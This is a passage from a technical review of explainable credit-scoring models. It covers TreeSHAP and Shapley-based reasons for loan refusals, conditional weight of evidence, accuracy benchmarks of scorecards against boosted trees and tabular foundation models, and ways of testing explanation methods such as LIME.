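The weight is the average fraction of her that would pass the other tests on the path. For each set S of the other variables on the path, the calculation multiplies "own" for the variables in S by "share" for the rest, then averages the products using the Shapley fractions. On a path with two variables, the weight is the average of the other variable's "own" and "share". For example, the leaf for high utilisation and a late payment adds 40 × (1 − 0.3) × (0 + ⅓)/2 = 4.67 percentage points to the value for utilisation.

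| Leaf | Value | Utilisation | Late payments | File age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 70%, late payment | 40% | 4.67 | −8.67 | |
| Above 70%, no late payment | 12.5% | 7.29 | 2.71 | |
| 70% or less, file under 3 years | 10% | −1.00 | | −1.00 |
| 70% or less, file 3 years or older | 3% | −1.80 | | 0.30 |
| Total | | 9.16 | −5.96 | −0.70 |

The totals add up to 2.5 percentage points, the difference between her 12.5% and the average of 10%. Utilisation is the only variable that raises her risk, which agrees with her path through the tree. File age gets −0.70 although her path never tests it. This is because, when her utilisation is treated as unknown, the calculation sends part of her weight down the lower branch, where an old file reduces risk.

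Step 3 saves computation because the Shapley fractions depend only on the size of a set. As the algorithm moves down the tree, it can keep one running total for each size instead of one for each set. At each leaf, it removes one variable at a time from the totals to get that variable's weight. The work grows with the number of leaves times the square of the depth. For 500 trees of depth six, this takes about a million steps per applicant, compared with more than 30 billion for the direct method with 20 variables.

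### Equal predictions, unequal reasons

The shares in step 2 come from the layout of the tree, and two trees with different layouts can make identical predictions. Suppose a model adds 1 to the log-odds of applicants with both high utilisation and a late payment, and nothing for anyone else. A tree can test utilisation first or late payments first. With the shares from the invented file, where 300 of 1,000 people have high utilisation, 200 have a late payment and 100 have both, an applicant with both gets these values:

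| Method | Utilisation | Late payment |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP, utilisation tested first | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| TreeSHAP, late payments tested first | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Shapley values averaged over all applicants | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Both trees give her the same score but different main reasons. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023), from the card issuer Discover, gives an example in which the training algorithm could plausibly produce either tree. The trees compute the same function, and their first splits are almost equally good. Yet TreeSHAP ranks the two variables differently between the trees for 27% of the records. More data would not help, because this version of TreeSHAP doesn't converge to the Shapley values in the last row, however large the file is. A bank that refitted its model on slightly different loans could therefore change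 its reasons for refusing someone without changing her score.

Filom and colleagues recommend marginal Shapley values, the kind in the last row. These replace the unknown variables with the values of actual applicants and average the model's scores, so they depend only on the model's predictions. The standard SHAP software calculates them with the "interventional" version of TreeSHAP, now the default. This version needs a set of background records, for which the documentation recommends 100 to 1,000. Using more records gives a more accurate answer but takes proportionally longer.

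CatBoost's symmetric trees have a leaf for every combination of answers, and the model stores how many training records reached each leaf. These counts are enough to compute the attribution values, so Filom and colleagues calculate them for every leaf in advance and store them in tables. For 500 trees of depth six, the tables hold at most 192,000 numbers, and explaining a decision means looking up one leaf per tree. The accuracy then depends on the whole training set instead of a few hundred background records. Trees from XGBoost and LightGBM are usually not symmetric, so their leaf counts alone are not enough.

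Conditional Shapley values fill in unknown variables with values typical of people who resemble the applicant in the known ones. This avoids records that can't exist, but it can attribute part of the score to a variable the model doesn't use if that variable is correlated with one it does. That fits badly with a rule that the reasons must relate to factors actually scored. Marginal Shapley values are safer in this respect, but they involve scoring some impossible records, as partial dependence does.

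### Which passing applicants?

Sudjianto and Burakov studied the choice of reference applicants on simulated credit bureau data, where they knew each applicant's true risk. They generated three hidden traits (financial stress, credit maturity and appetite for credit) and derived six groups of variables from them: revolving credit, late payments, file age, recent credit seeking, instalment debt and public records such as bankruptcies. A formula turned these variables into a probability of default. They repeated the experiment five times with 300,000 records each time, and the average default rate was 8.7%.

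The researchers fitted an XGBoost model and declined the riskiest 20% of applicants. They compared each declined applicant with 50 approved applicants whose log-odds were within 0.3 of the cutoff. To avoid impossible records, they swapped whole groups of features, so that utilisation, balance and limit always came from the same person. Six groups give only 64 combinations per comparison, so the Shapley values could be computed exactly.

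Sudjianto and Burakov chose the 50 reference applicants either at random or by similarity, picking those who shared the most leaves with the declined applicant. Switching between the two methods changed the leading reason for 32% of the declined applicants. Errors in the model mattered much less. With the same reference applicants, the fitted model and the true formula agreed on the leading reason for 93% of people, and models from XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost agreed for at least 94%.

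One applicant, whom they selected as an extreme case, had an account 90 or more days late and used 53% of a large credit limit:

| | Applicant | Random passing applicants | Similar passing applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| Credit limit | $30,809 | $15,936 | $29,493 |
| Accounts 30 or more days late | 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Accounts 90 or more days late | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
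| Oldest account, in months | 294 | 81 | 181 |
| **Contribution to the gap in log-odds** | | | |
| Late payments | | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Revolving credit | | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| File age | | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Other three groups together | | −0.44 | 0.01 |

The random group used as much of its credit as the applicant did, so revolving credit didn't count against the applicant. The people in the similar group all had late payments but used only half as much of their credit, so revolving credit became the main reason. In the first comparison, the late payments contributed more than the whole gap of 1.76 because other parts of the record offset some of their effect.

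Comparing a declined applicant with similar applicants who got credit shows what set her apart from them. But choosing people who share her worst problem removes much of that problem from the explanation. Listing several reasons reduces this effect, since late payments would still come second in the notice based on similar applicants. A notice based on the random group would leave out revolving credit entirely.

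It is also unclear whether the similar group satisfies Regulation B. The CFPB's near-passing comparison uses the average for everyone around the passing mark. Using the similar group changes the leading reason for a third of applicants, so it is hard to call the two methods substantially similar. Sudjianto and Burakov leave the choice of reference applicants to the lender and note that the official interpretations don't specifically address grouped Shapley values.

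In the table's first comparison, an account history of more than 24 years counts against the applicant. Sudjianto and Burakov built the simulation so that a short account history reduces risk for heavy users of credit, and the model learned this correctly. A lender that found such a reason in real data would have to decide whether it was prepared to give it to applicants, since the official interpretations don't let it drop a principal reason for looking odd. The remedy is to constrain the model before it goes into use.

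Even after an accurate division among groups, the lender must still pick the wording that fits the applicant. "Revolving credit" covers a high balance, a low limit and high utilisation. The applicant's balance was about twice the similar group's and the limit was about the same, so utilisation is the natural choice.

### Conditional weight of evidence

A reason for refusal explains the model's score. Credit analysts also ask how much a characteristic reveals about the risk of default, and Sudjianto and Burakov propose measuring this with conditional weight of evidence. It is the log-odds of default given the whole record, minus the log-odds given everything except that characteristic. If people whose records match the applicant's in everything except revolving credit default 10% of the time, and including her revolving credit raises the estimate to 20%, then her revolving credit has a conditional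 weight of evidence of 0.81. The 10% is an average over the balances and limits such people have, not the risk of someone with no debt.

The ordinary weight of evidence on a scorecard counts information shared by several features once for each feature. In the simulation, utilisation below 20% had an ordinary weight of evidence of −1.71. Given the rest of the record, its weight averaged only −0.49 for people with established files and −0.12 for those with files under four years old. Low utilisation is a sign of low financial stress, but a clean payment record already provides much of the same information.

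Conditional weights of evidence don't add up to the total as points do. If a file records the same late payment twice, each copy has a conditional weight of zero, because the other copy already contains the information. Two variables that are informative only in combination are each assigned the whole effect. Averaging over every order in which the groups could become known, as with Shapley values, gives weights that do add up. Averaging over the possible values of a missing characteristic has to use probabilities rather than log-odds. If the characteristic is equally likely to make an applicant's log-odds 0 or 4, the average of the log-odds is 2, but the average probability corresponds to log-odds of 1.05.

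The measure can be estimated by fitting one model with the characteristic and one without, then subtracting. Sudjianto and Burakov got smaller errors by training the second model to predict the first model's probabilities instead of actual defaults. Probabilities are less noisy than yes-or-no outcomes, and the two models share errors that partly cancel in the subtraction. Across the six groups, the typical error was 0.09 to 0.18 with this method and 0.15 to 0.21 with separately fitted models.

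For revolving credit and late payments, where the true values vary a lot between applicants, the estimates had the right sign in at least 99% of cases where the true value exceeded 0.25 in absolute value. For instalment debt, the true values were so small that the estimates, with an error of 0.09, were barely better than assuming zero for everyone.

The clearest gain over the ordinary weight of evidence was for file age, whose effect the simulation reverses. Among people using more than half of their credit, the averages were:

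| File age | True conditional value | Estimate | Ordinary weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 48 months | −0.45 | −0.41 | 0.08 |
| 48 months or more | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.00 |

Where file age mattered, the ordinary weight of evidence had the right sign for only 28% of people. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this reversal to expose the weakness, so the figure is weak evidence of how often it occurs in real lending. Their estimates also relied on an accurate full model, and they did not test them with a poor one.

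A third method, closer to the scorecard, counts defaulters and non-defaulters among records that share many leaves with the applicant. It improved on the ordinary weight of evidence for every group but needed a lot of data. For revolving credit, its error rose from 0.22 with 100,000 records to 0.62 with 2,500.

The lender's past decisions also affect the measure. In the simulation, an earlier policy had approved 69% of applicants and turned away many heavy users of credit. Approved applicants with a given payment history therefore had lower utilisation and lower risk than all applicants with that history, and high utilisation looks worse when compared with this safer group. For applicants the current model declined, using only approved accounts changed the conditional weight of evidence by an average of 0.54 for revolving credit and 0.74 for late payments. A lender that sees repayment only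 on its own loans would overstate the evidence for most of the people it declines.

For the applicant with the 90-day late account, the true conditional weight of evidence is 2.01 for late payments and 1.05 for revolving credit. Both characteristics raise the odds of default, and neither figure depends on a choice of passing applicants. That doesn't make the figures legal reasons, because they describe how default varies in the population, and the notice has to explain the score the lender used.

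### Results on the HELOC data

Sudjianto and Burakov then applied both measures to 9,443 records from the HELOC data. They left out the bureau's overall risk score, put the other 21 variables into six groups and set a cutoff that approved half of the applicants. Nobody knows the true conditional values for these people, so the results are only the methods' estimates.

| Group | Leading reason for refusal | Average contribution to the gap | Average conditional weight of evidence |
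|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 39% | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Revolving credit | 32% | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| File age | 20% | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Inquiries | 6% | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Number and mix of accounts | 4% | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Instalment debt | 0% | 0.01 | 0.04 |

On average, the two measures are much closer here than in the simulation's extreme case. They differ by at most 0.07 for the two largest groups. These are averages over declined applicants, so the measures could still differ widely for individuals.

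The estimates for the smaller groups are shaky. Estimates from the method with separate models and the method that predicts the full model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.87 for revolving credit, but only 0.50 for the number and mix of accounts and 0.35 for instalment debt. The reasons for refusal also rest on little data. Each declined applicant was compared with 30 people just inside the cutoff, and each random division of the data had only 45 to 76 such people. A lender with a file this small has little room to choose similar reference applicants.

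## Accuracy on credit data: scorecards, single trees, rules and boosting

A lender that replaces its scorecard with a boosted model gets better predictions but loses a table that anyone can read. On credit data, the gain in AUC ranges from almost nothing to about 0.05. Much of this variation comes from how good the simple model was.

### From 41 methods to 33

*Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring* (Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues, 2015) was the standard reference for a decade. It compared 41 methods on eight real credit datasets using six measures of accuracy. In *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026) summarize the result as a consistent gain of 3 to 5 points of AUC for ensembles, which combine many models.

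Earlier evidence was limited. In a draft of their benchmark study, Lessmann and colleagues reviewed 45 studies, and the median study used one dataset with 959 records. Most relied on the same two small datasets, from Germany and Australia. They also warned that people who invent a method tend to tune it more carefully than the methods they compare it with.

Lessmann and Baesens have since repeated the exercise with other colleagues. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, tested 33 methods on 14 default datasets with 1,000 to 532,428 borrowers each, two of them private. They divided each dataset into five parts and tested on each part in turn, after training on the others. These are averages over all 14 datasets. The last column is the actual default rate minus the average estimate, in percentage points:

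| Method | AUC | Brier score | Underestimate of defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | 0.125 | 1.42 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.760 | 0.127 | 0.68 |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | 0.133 | −1.27 |
| LightGBM | 0.747 | 0.132 | not given |
| Random forest | 0.739 | 0.136 | not given |
| XGBoost | 0.725 | 0.135 | not given |
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.144 | 0.08 |

CatBoost beats logistic regression by 3.5 points, in line with the 2015 result. XGBoost beats logistic regression by only one point and trails CatBoost by 2.5, although the two libraries are variations on one method. Each method that needed tuning got 20 trials per training run, and a lender that ran more trials would probably close some of the gap between XGBoost and CatBoost. It is therefore hard to tell whether a difference of a point or two comes from the model type or the settings.

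The top two methods are tabular foundation models, neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of artificial tables. The lender gives the network its past loans with their outcomes, plus the new applicants, and the network returns probabilities without being fitted to the lender's data. TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than CatBoost on 13 of the 14 datasets, all except the large Home Credit file. The margin is often small. Baesens and colleagues treat differences below one point as negligible, and they estimate a 57% probability that TabPFN-3 is better and a 43% probability that the two are practically equal.

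TabPFN-3 also underestimated the default rate on every dataset, so a lender would have to recalibrate it before applying a fixed cutoff. Logistic regression has almost no such bias because fitting its intercept makes its average estimate match the default rate in the training data. The new networks are harder to interpret than boosting because they have no trees to inspect, TreeSHAP doesn't apply to them, and the score depends on which past loans the lender supplies.

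Single trees do worse than any of these ensembles, although the recent evidence is less detailed. In *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025), random forests, XGBoost and ordinary gradient boosting consistently beat both single trees and logistic regression. Baesens and colleagues did not include single trees or rule ensembles.

### What one point of AUC is worth

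Suppose a lender has 100,000 applicants, 10% of whom would default, and approves the safest 80%. As in the first section, a repaid loan earns 100 and a default loses 600. Suppose also that defaulters' and non-defaulters' scores each follow a bell curve, and that the two curves are equally wide.

Raising the AUC from 0.75 to 0.76 reduces defaults among the 80,000 approved loans from about 5,050 to about 4,890. The lender replaces about 150 defaulters with people who repay, and each replacement adds 700 to profit. Profit therefore rises by about 106,000, or 2.4%, from 4.47 million to 4.57 million. If only 2% of applicants would default, the same increase in AUC prevents about 35 defaults and adds 24,000 to profit.

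Under the first set of assumptions, the 3.5-point difference between logistic regression and CatBoost would be worth roughly 370,000 for every 100,000 applications. The 0.2 points that deeper trees added on the Taiwan data (see the section on shallow trees) would be worth about 20,000, which would have to cover the cost of extra validation, monitoring and explanation.

The real value can differ a lot from this, because AUC counts every pair of a defaulter and a non-defaulter. A model can gain a point of AUC by better separating very safe applicants from fairly safe ones, which changes no decisions. Banks may also gain from lower regulatory capital requirements. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, cite an estimate that machine learning could cut these by 12.4% to 17%, which might matter more to a large bank than the avoided defaults.

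### Lending Club with ten variables

To build a model that a supervisor could read, Schwartz, Wang and Fang trained XGBoost on all 87 variables in the Lending Club data, ranked the variables by their Shapley values, and fitted readable models using the top-ranked ones. They trained the models on loans issued up to July 2015 and tested them on loans issued from August 2015 to December 2018. About 20% of the loans defaulted.

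| Model | AUC, all variables | AUC, top 20 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.665 | not given |
| XGBoost | 0.669 | 0.664 |
| Explainable boosting machine (EBM) | 0.674 | 0.672 |

Cutting the variables to 20 lowered the EBM's accuracy by 0.2 points, and accuracy hardly improved beyond ten variables. Replacing variables that overlapped with higher-ranked ones recovered a little of the loss. Adding nine two-variable tables to the EBM raised the best of their measures by 0.4%, so they suggest that a lender could leave the tables out.

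Schwartz and colleagues say it is well established that boosting outperforms logistic regression, but XGBoost's advantage here is 0.3 points. They say they did not tune the first models extensively, so XGBoost might have done better with more tuning. They also gave extra weight to defaulters in training, which inflates the estimated probabilities of default, and reported no calibration measure.

One of their reasons for distrusting interactions was that the EBM's table for loan amount and income seemed to rate small loans to high earners as riskier than large loans to low earners. This reason is weaker than it looks, because a table means little until a reader adds it to the separate curves for its two variables, as the section on shallow trees showed. Here, those curves ran the expected way.

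### Penalised logistic tree regression

The same study included penalised logistic tree regression (PLTR), which adds simple yes-or-no variables from tiny trees to a logistic regression. Its inventors reported in 2022 that it predicted default significantly better than ordinary logistic regression on four real credit datasets and about as well as a random forest. The procedure has two steps:

```
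1. a. For every variable j, fit a tree with one split:
        v_j  = 1 if x_j is above the cut point, otherwise 0
   b. For every pair j, k, with j the more informative, fit a tree
      with two splits:
        w_jk = 1 if x_j is below its cut point and x_k is above its own,
               otherwise 0
2. Fit one logistic regression to all the x, v and w,
   with a lasso-type penalty
```

In the invented file of 1,000 applicants, utilisation separates defaulters from the rest slightly better than late payments do. The first step therefore gives one variable for utilisation above 70%, another for a late payment, and a third for a late payment combined with utilisation of 70% or less. A regression on these three variables alone, with no penalty, gives them weights of 1.28, 1.54 and −0.31. A late payment thus adds 1.54 to the log-odds of default for applicants with utilisation above 70%, and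 1.23 for everyone else. The penalty would shrink the third weight and might reduce it to zero, leaving an ordinary two-variable scorecard.

Like PLTR, RuleFit runs a penalised regression on linear terms and conditions taken from trees. But RuleFit takes its rules from hundreds of boosted trees that can use any of the variables, so it may include rules with five conditions and ten versions of a utilisation rule with different cut points. PLTR grows one tree for each variable and each pair of variables, so no rule has more than two conditions and the user knows the list of candidates in advance. Ten variables give PLTR 65 candidates (10 originals, 10 single splits and 45 pairs), compared with about 2,000 rules in RuleFit at its default settings. But with 87 variables, PLTR would have 3,915 candidates.

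PLTR also uses the adaptive lasso, which penalises a term less if a preliminary regression found it important. This reduces the shrinkage that makes short RuleFit models inaccurate. PLTR is coarse, however, because it gives a variable one slope and very few steps, while a scorecard can follow a rise and fall in risk across five groups. On the Lending Club data, PLTR was less accurate than both XGBoost and the EBM. An EBM without tables is also easy to read, so the case for PLTR there is weak.

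### A scorecard with a boosted correction

Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire keep the scorecard and use boosted trees to correct its errors. They fit a logistic regression on weights of evidence, train 300 to 500 small trees on the differences between its estimates and the outcomes, and add part of the trees' output to the scorecard's probability. The share they add grows with the scorecard's uncertainty and is largest when its estimate is 50%. Finally, they apply Platt scaling, which fits a small logistic regression on held-out records to turn the results into calibrated probabilities.

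| Data | Model | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Logistic regression | 0.719 | 0.207 |
| | XGBoost | 0.775 | 0.177 |
| | Hybrid, calibrated | 0.776 | 0.136 |
| East Africa | Logistic regression | 0.854 | 0.158 |
| | Logistic regression, calibrated | 0.854 | 0.088 |
| | XGBoost | 0.873 | 0.143 |
| | Hybrid, calibrated | 0.869 | 0.085 |

The hybrid matches XGBoost on the Taiwan data and scores 0.4 points lower on the East African data. The large improvements in the Brier score are less impressive, because calibration mostly corrected a problem introduced in training. Kanziga and colleagues had given defaulters extra weight, which pushed the probabilities too high. Predicting 22% for every Taiwanese cardholder would score 0.172, which is better than either the logistic regression or XGBoost. On the East African data, calibrating the logistic regression alone gave nearly all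 of the improvement.

The East African results are also weak evidence about default, because the outcome is whether a person has a bank account. Kanziga and colleagues use this as a stand-in for a lender's decision about whom to consider at all. The data come from household surveys of 23,524 people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. To represent applicants with little credit history, they selected people who scored low on education, phone access and formal work. In this group the hybrid's AUC was 0.840, compared with 0.782 for logistic regression and 0.856 for XGBoost. That suggests boosting helps most where the scorecard has the least information, but only about 37 of the 1,559 people in the group had an account, and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

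This barely simplifies the model, which still contains hundreds of trees. But the lender can measure how much of each score comes from the scorecard, by dividing the scorecard's probability by the sum of that probability and the size of the correction. Kanziga and colleagues call a score fully interpretable if this ratio is at least 0.9 and driven by machine learning if it is below 0.7.

The measure depends on whether default or repayment is coded as 1. If the trees suggest adding 10 percentage points, then with the weights chosen for the East African data, an applicant whose scorecard estimate of default is 50% gets 8 of those points and a ratio of 0.86. An applicant at 5% gets only 3.1 points, but her ratio is 0.61, so her score counts as driven by machine learning. If the lender modelled repayment instead, her scorecard estimate would be 95%, and the same correction would give a ratio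 of 0.97. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and suggest working in log-odds instead.

On the Taiwan data, 65% of cardholders fell into the group driven by machine learning, and 12.5% of them defaulted. That rate is close to the 14% break-even point from the first section, so many close decisions would be in this group, and a declined applicant would often need reasons from the trees as well as the scorecard. Those reasons would be on different scales, because the scorecard adds up log-odds and the trees add to the probability. In East Africa, the group included 68% of people with primary education or less but only 36% of those with more schooling.

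### Cutting an equation down to a rule

Lumadjeng and colleagues simplified the 42-variable loan equation mentioned in the first section by removing one kind of information at a time. Pruning drops the variables with the smallest exponents. The directional rule also drops the exponents' sizes, keeping only whether each variable raises or lowers risk. The scorecard version keeps rough sizes as points from 1 to 5 but reduces each variable to one yes-or-no question, whether it is above or below the median. The tally counts the yes answers to these questions.

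The accuracy measure is PR-AUC, which summarises, across all cutoffs, the share of people flagged as risky who default. A random ranking has a PR-AUC equal to the default rate, which is 0.101 for the loans and 0.221 for the Taiwan cardholders.

| Version | PR-AUC, loans | PR-AUC, Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Full equation | 0.886 | 0.380 |
| Pruned equation | 0.885 | 0.377 |
| Directional rule | 0.642 | 0.381 |
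| Scorecard | 0.329 | 0.303 |
| Tally | 0.300 | 0.334 |

Dropping 35 of the 42 loan variables barely reduced accuracy. Dropping the sizes of the exponents reduced it a lot for the loans but not for the cardholders. Splitting every variable at its median did the most harm, and on the Taiwan data the tally, which used no points, was more accurate than the scorecard. These results reflect poorly on scorecards, but the scorecards were deliberately crude. Their points came straight from the exponents of a different model, whereas Poretschkin's card had five groups for utilisation and used a regression to set the points.

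A bigger problem with the loan results is that the variables include total payments so far, interest received and the time since the last payment, which a lender can't know when someone applies. The high scores therefore apply to monitoring existing loans. The seven-variable rule also treats high income as a sign of default, which is easy to understand but hard to justify. Because the comparison has no boosted model, it shows only how much accuracy is lost by shortening the equation, not how much is lost by using an equation instead of boosting.

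On the Taiwan data, the short directional rule was as accurate as the full equation it came from but ranked people quite differently, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between their scores. An applicant near the cutoff could therefore get different answers from the two.

Lumadjeng and colleagues also showed the versions to 36 people without telling them how accurate each was. Finance and risk professionals chose the directional rule 57% of the time, while AI researchers chose the scorecard or tally 72% of the time. On average, people rated the three simpler forms easier to understand than the pruned equation, but the sample is too small to determine which form a loan officer should get.

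### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. She reasoned that a second, simpler model can't explain the original with complete accuracy, because then it would make the original unnecessary. She also called the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for data with meaningful variables, where different methods often do about equally well after careful preparation. Finally, she argued that if many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one is probably simple. The near-ties between trees in the first section are a small example of this.

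Credit data support her or not depending on which simple model stands in for "interpretable":

| Data | Logistic regression | Sum of curves, with or without tables | Boosted trees | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 0.719 | 0.773 | 0.775 | Kanziga and colleagues; Yang and colleagues for the curves |
| Lending Club | 0.665 | 0.674 | 0.669 | Schwartz and colleagues |
| A million mortgages | – | 0.856 | 0.861 | Hu and colleagues |
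| Average of 14 datasets | 0.715 | – | 0.750 | Baesens and colleagues |

The first row is only a rough comparison because it combines two studies that used different variables and test records. Still, boosting's 5.6-point advantage on the Taiwan data nearly disappears when compared with a model made of 18 smooth curves. The advantage comes almost entirely from fitting a curved effect for each variable, which a person can see on a chart, and not from interactions between variables. The HELOC results support this, since rules with a single condition matched boosted trees there.

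The mortgage data are the best evidence against her view. With a million records, enough to rule out most of the noise, boosting still beat the best readable model by half a point. In the hypothetical portfolio above, which assumes losses of 600 each, half a point is worth about 50,000 per 100,000 applications, and mortgage losses are much larger. The mortgage data therefore show a small trade-off between accuracy and readability.

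Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, found a larger gap on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where a neural network had an AUC of 0.792 and a logistic regression 0.734. Under the network, a disadvantaged group received favourable decisions at 58% of the rate for everyone else, compared with 67% under logistic regression. Like the 14-dataset benchmark, this study tested logistic regression, so it doesn't show that a sum of curves would lose by as much.

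Foundation models make the claim harder to defend. TabPFN-3 beat logistic regression on all 14 datasets in the benchmark, by an average of five points, but the benchmark did not include an EBM. TabPFN-3's largest gains over CatBoost tended to come on smaller datasets, where a lender might have assumed that a scorecard was good enough.

Rudin's advice is easier to follow for a lender that also builds the boosted model, because otherwise the lender can't know whether its readable model scores 0.2 or five points lower. According to Schwartz and colleagues, the European Banking Authority advises banks to avoid overly complex capital models when simpler ones give similar results. A bank needs a benchmark to judge whether the results are similar.

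### What can tilt a comparison

**Dataset size matters mostly through the number of defaulters.** Baesens and colleagues shrank their larger datasets and reran four methods with default hyperparameters. With 750 records, CatBoost had an AUC of 0.677 and logistic regression 0.673. In a separate test on six large datasets, CatBoost led by 0.770 to 0.716 when 15% of borrowers defaulted. When they removed defaulters until the default rate fell to 0.25%, logistic regression led by 0.689 to 0.683. At that rate, the Taiwan dataset would contain about 59 defaulters, far too few for hundreds of trees to learn from.

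The way variables are prepared can favour either logistic regression or tree-based models. On the Lending Club data, the applicant's FICO score was the most important variable for logistic regression and XGBoost and the second most important for the EBM. Because that score is itself the output of a credit model, a logistic regression that uses it benefits from the earlier modelling and loses less accuracy by being simple. Baesens and colleagues standardised the variables for their logistic regression but describe no grouping into weights of evidence, so their baseline is cruder than a scorecard that a bank would use. For datasets with more than 99 variables, they also replaced the original variables with up to 99 weighted sums of them. This may reduce the accuracy of trees, which split on one variable at a time, more than that of a regression.

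When a random split puts loans from the same years in both the training and test sets, a flexible model's test score benefits from patterns that will not last beyond those years. Schwartz and colleagues tested on later loans and found a small gap between models, as this reasoning predicts. But they did not repeat the test with a random split, so the FICO score could equally explain the small gap. Their test also left out loans that were still running. Lending Club's loans lasted three or five years, so the 2018 loans that had already ended were mostly early repayments and early defaults.

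The hardest problem is that no dataset contains the outcomes of declined applicants. If an old scorecard rejected most people with high utilisation, utilisation varies little among the accepted applicants and predicts little. A new model that relies on other variables may then look better than it would on everyone who applies. Lending to a random sample of applicants would solve this problem. Monedo did this with 1,967 loans, 66% of which went bad. At 100 earned per repaid loan and 600 lost per default, such an experiment would cost about 710,000, nearly seven times what one point of AUC is worth on 100,000 applications.

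## Testing explanation methods on credit models

A lender that explains refusals with Shapley values or a similar method has to know whether the explanations are right. In 2022 the CFPB told lenders to validate the accuracy of any method that approximates a complex model to explain it. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, point out that the CFPB didn't say how to do so. Researchers often test such checks on boosted credit models because these models predict well and lenders use them. TreeSHAP can also compute the models' exact Shapley values for a given set of reference applicants, so researchers can measure how much a cruder method's results differ from them.

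### Challengers and answer keys

A bank that keeps its scorecard can still fit a boosted model to the same records and compare the two during validation, when it checks a model before and after putting it into use. The boosted model is only a challenger and does not decide applications. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* calls machine learning a viable challenger to traditional credit models.

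The difference in AUC between the two models is an estimate of how much the scorecard misses, and an analyst can find where it misses by looking at the applicants on whom the models disagree. Suppose the challenger is the two-input model from the section on shallow trees, and the scorecard has the same main effects but no interaction. Their estimates nearly match except for people with both high utilisation and a late payment, for whom the scorecard's estimate is 11 percentage points lower. The analyst can then add a variable to the scorecard that combines the two inputs and check whether the gap in AUC closes.

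Explanation methods help choose variables for credit models by ranking them. Schwartz and colleagues used Shapley values from XGBoost to choose inputs for readable models. Llop Torrent, Visani and Bagli (2020), in *PSD2 AI Explainable Model for Credit Scoring*, built 106 variables from bank-account transactions, dropped 27 near-duplicates, and used a CatBoost model's Shapley values to select 20 of the rest. A poor ranking does limited harm in this role because a bad choice of variables shows up as a lower AUC, whereas there is no similar check on the reasons given in letters to declined applicants.

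In the answer-key test, the tester takes a model that anyone can read, runs the explanation method on it as if it were opaque, and compares the explanation with how the model actually works. A scorecard suits this test well, but the tester must fix the reference applicants before judging any explanations. As the section on declined applicants showed, the main reason for a refusal on the same scorecard can be utilisation or a late payment, depending on which applicants are used for comparison.

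Researchers can also test explanations on artificial data, where they know which variables matter, as in Friedman and Popescu's 2008 test. However, this tests the model and the explanation together. If a method leaves out a variable that matters, the boosted model may never have learned its effect. SUERF's *Should we trust the credit decisions provided by machine learning models* describes a comparison on artificial data in which SHAP captured the relevant variables better than the alternatives, but its explanations varied a lot with the dataset and the model.

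### LIME

TreeSHAP works only on trees. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, works on any model that returns a score:

```
1. Create many artificial applicants by randomly changing
   the real applicant's values
2. Score them all with the model
3. Fit a linear model to the scores, giving more weight to
   the artificial applicants who are most like her
4. Report the variables with the largest weights
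```

LIME's explanation depends on how wide a neighbourhood it samples around the applicant. Suppose a boosted model adds 0.9 to the log-odds above 70% utilisation and nothing below, and the applicant is at 82%. If LIME spreads its artificial applicants evenly between 72% and 92%, they all get the 0.9, so the fitted line is flat and utilisation seems not to matter. If it spreads them evenly between 64% and 100%, the line fitted to the same model rises by 0.21 for every ten points of utilisation.

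*OptiLIME* (2020) identifies the random draw in step 1 as the main source of LIME's instability. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) shows the effect on a gradient boosting model for credit risk. With well-chosen settings, repeated runs gave consistent explanations for a reliable borrower, based on the credit bureau's score and the absence of unpaid instalments, but with badly chosen settings each run gave a different line for the same person. Once the lender has fixed the reference applicants, TreeSHAP has no random step, so running it twice on the same model gives the same reasons.

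### How to score an explanation

| Criterion | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | Change the variables that the explanation names and see how far the estimated risk falls, or find applicants with the same values of those variables and count how many the model approves |
| Stability | Explain the same decision again after resampling the data, and compare the lists of reasons |
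| Agreement with a known answer | Explain a readable model and compare the result with its true contributions |
| Length | Count the rules and conditions, or the variables needed to cover most of the total contribution |
| Usefulness | Give readers a task, or check whether acting on the explanation would get the applicant approved |

A test of whether an explanation agrees with the model can't show whom the lender should compare the applicant with. The two-input model, for example, declines only applicants with both high utilisation and a late payment. It approves 70% of all applicants with a late payment and 80% of those with high utilisation, so a late payment is the stronger sign of refusal. Removing the applicant's late payment lowers her estimate from 57% to 12%, while removing her high utilisation lowers it only to 18%. If an explanation may name only one reason, both tests favour the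 late payment. But the CFPB's comparison with people near the cutoff makes utilisation the reason, because those people have late payments too.

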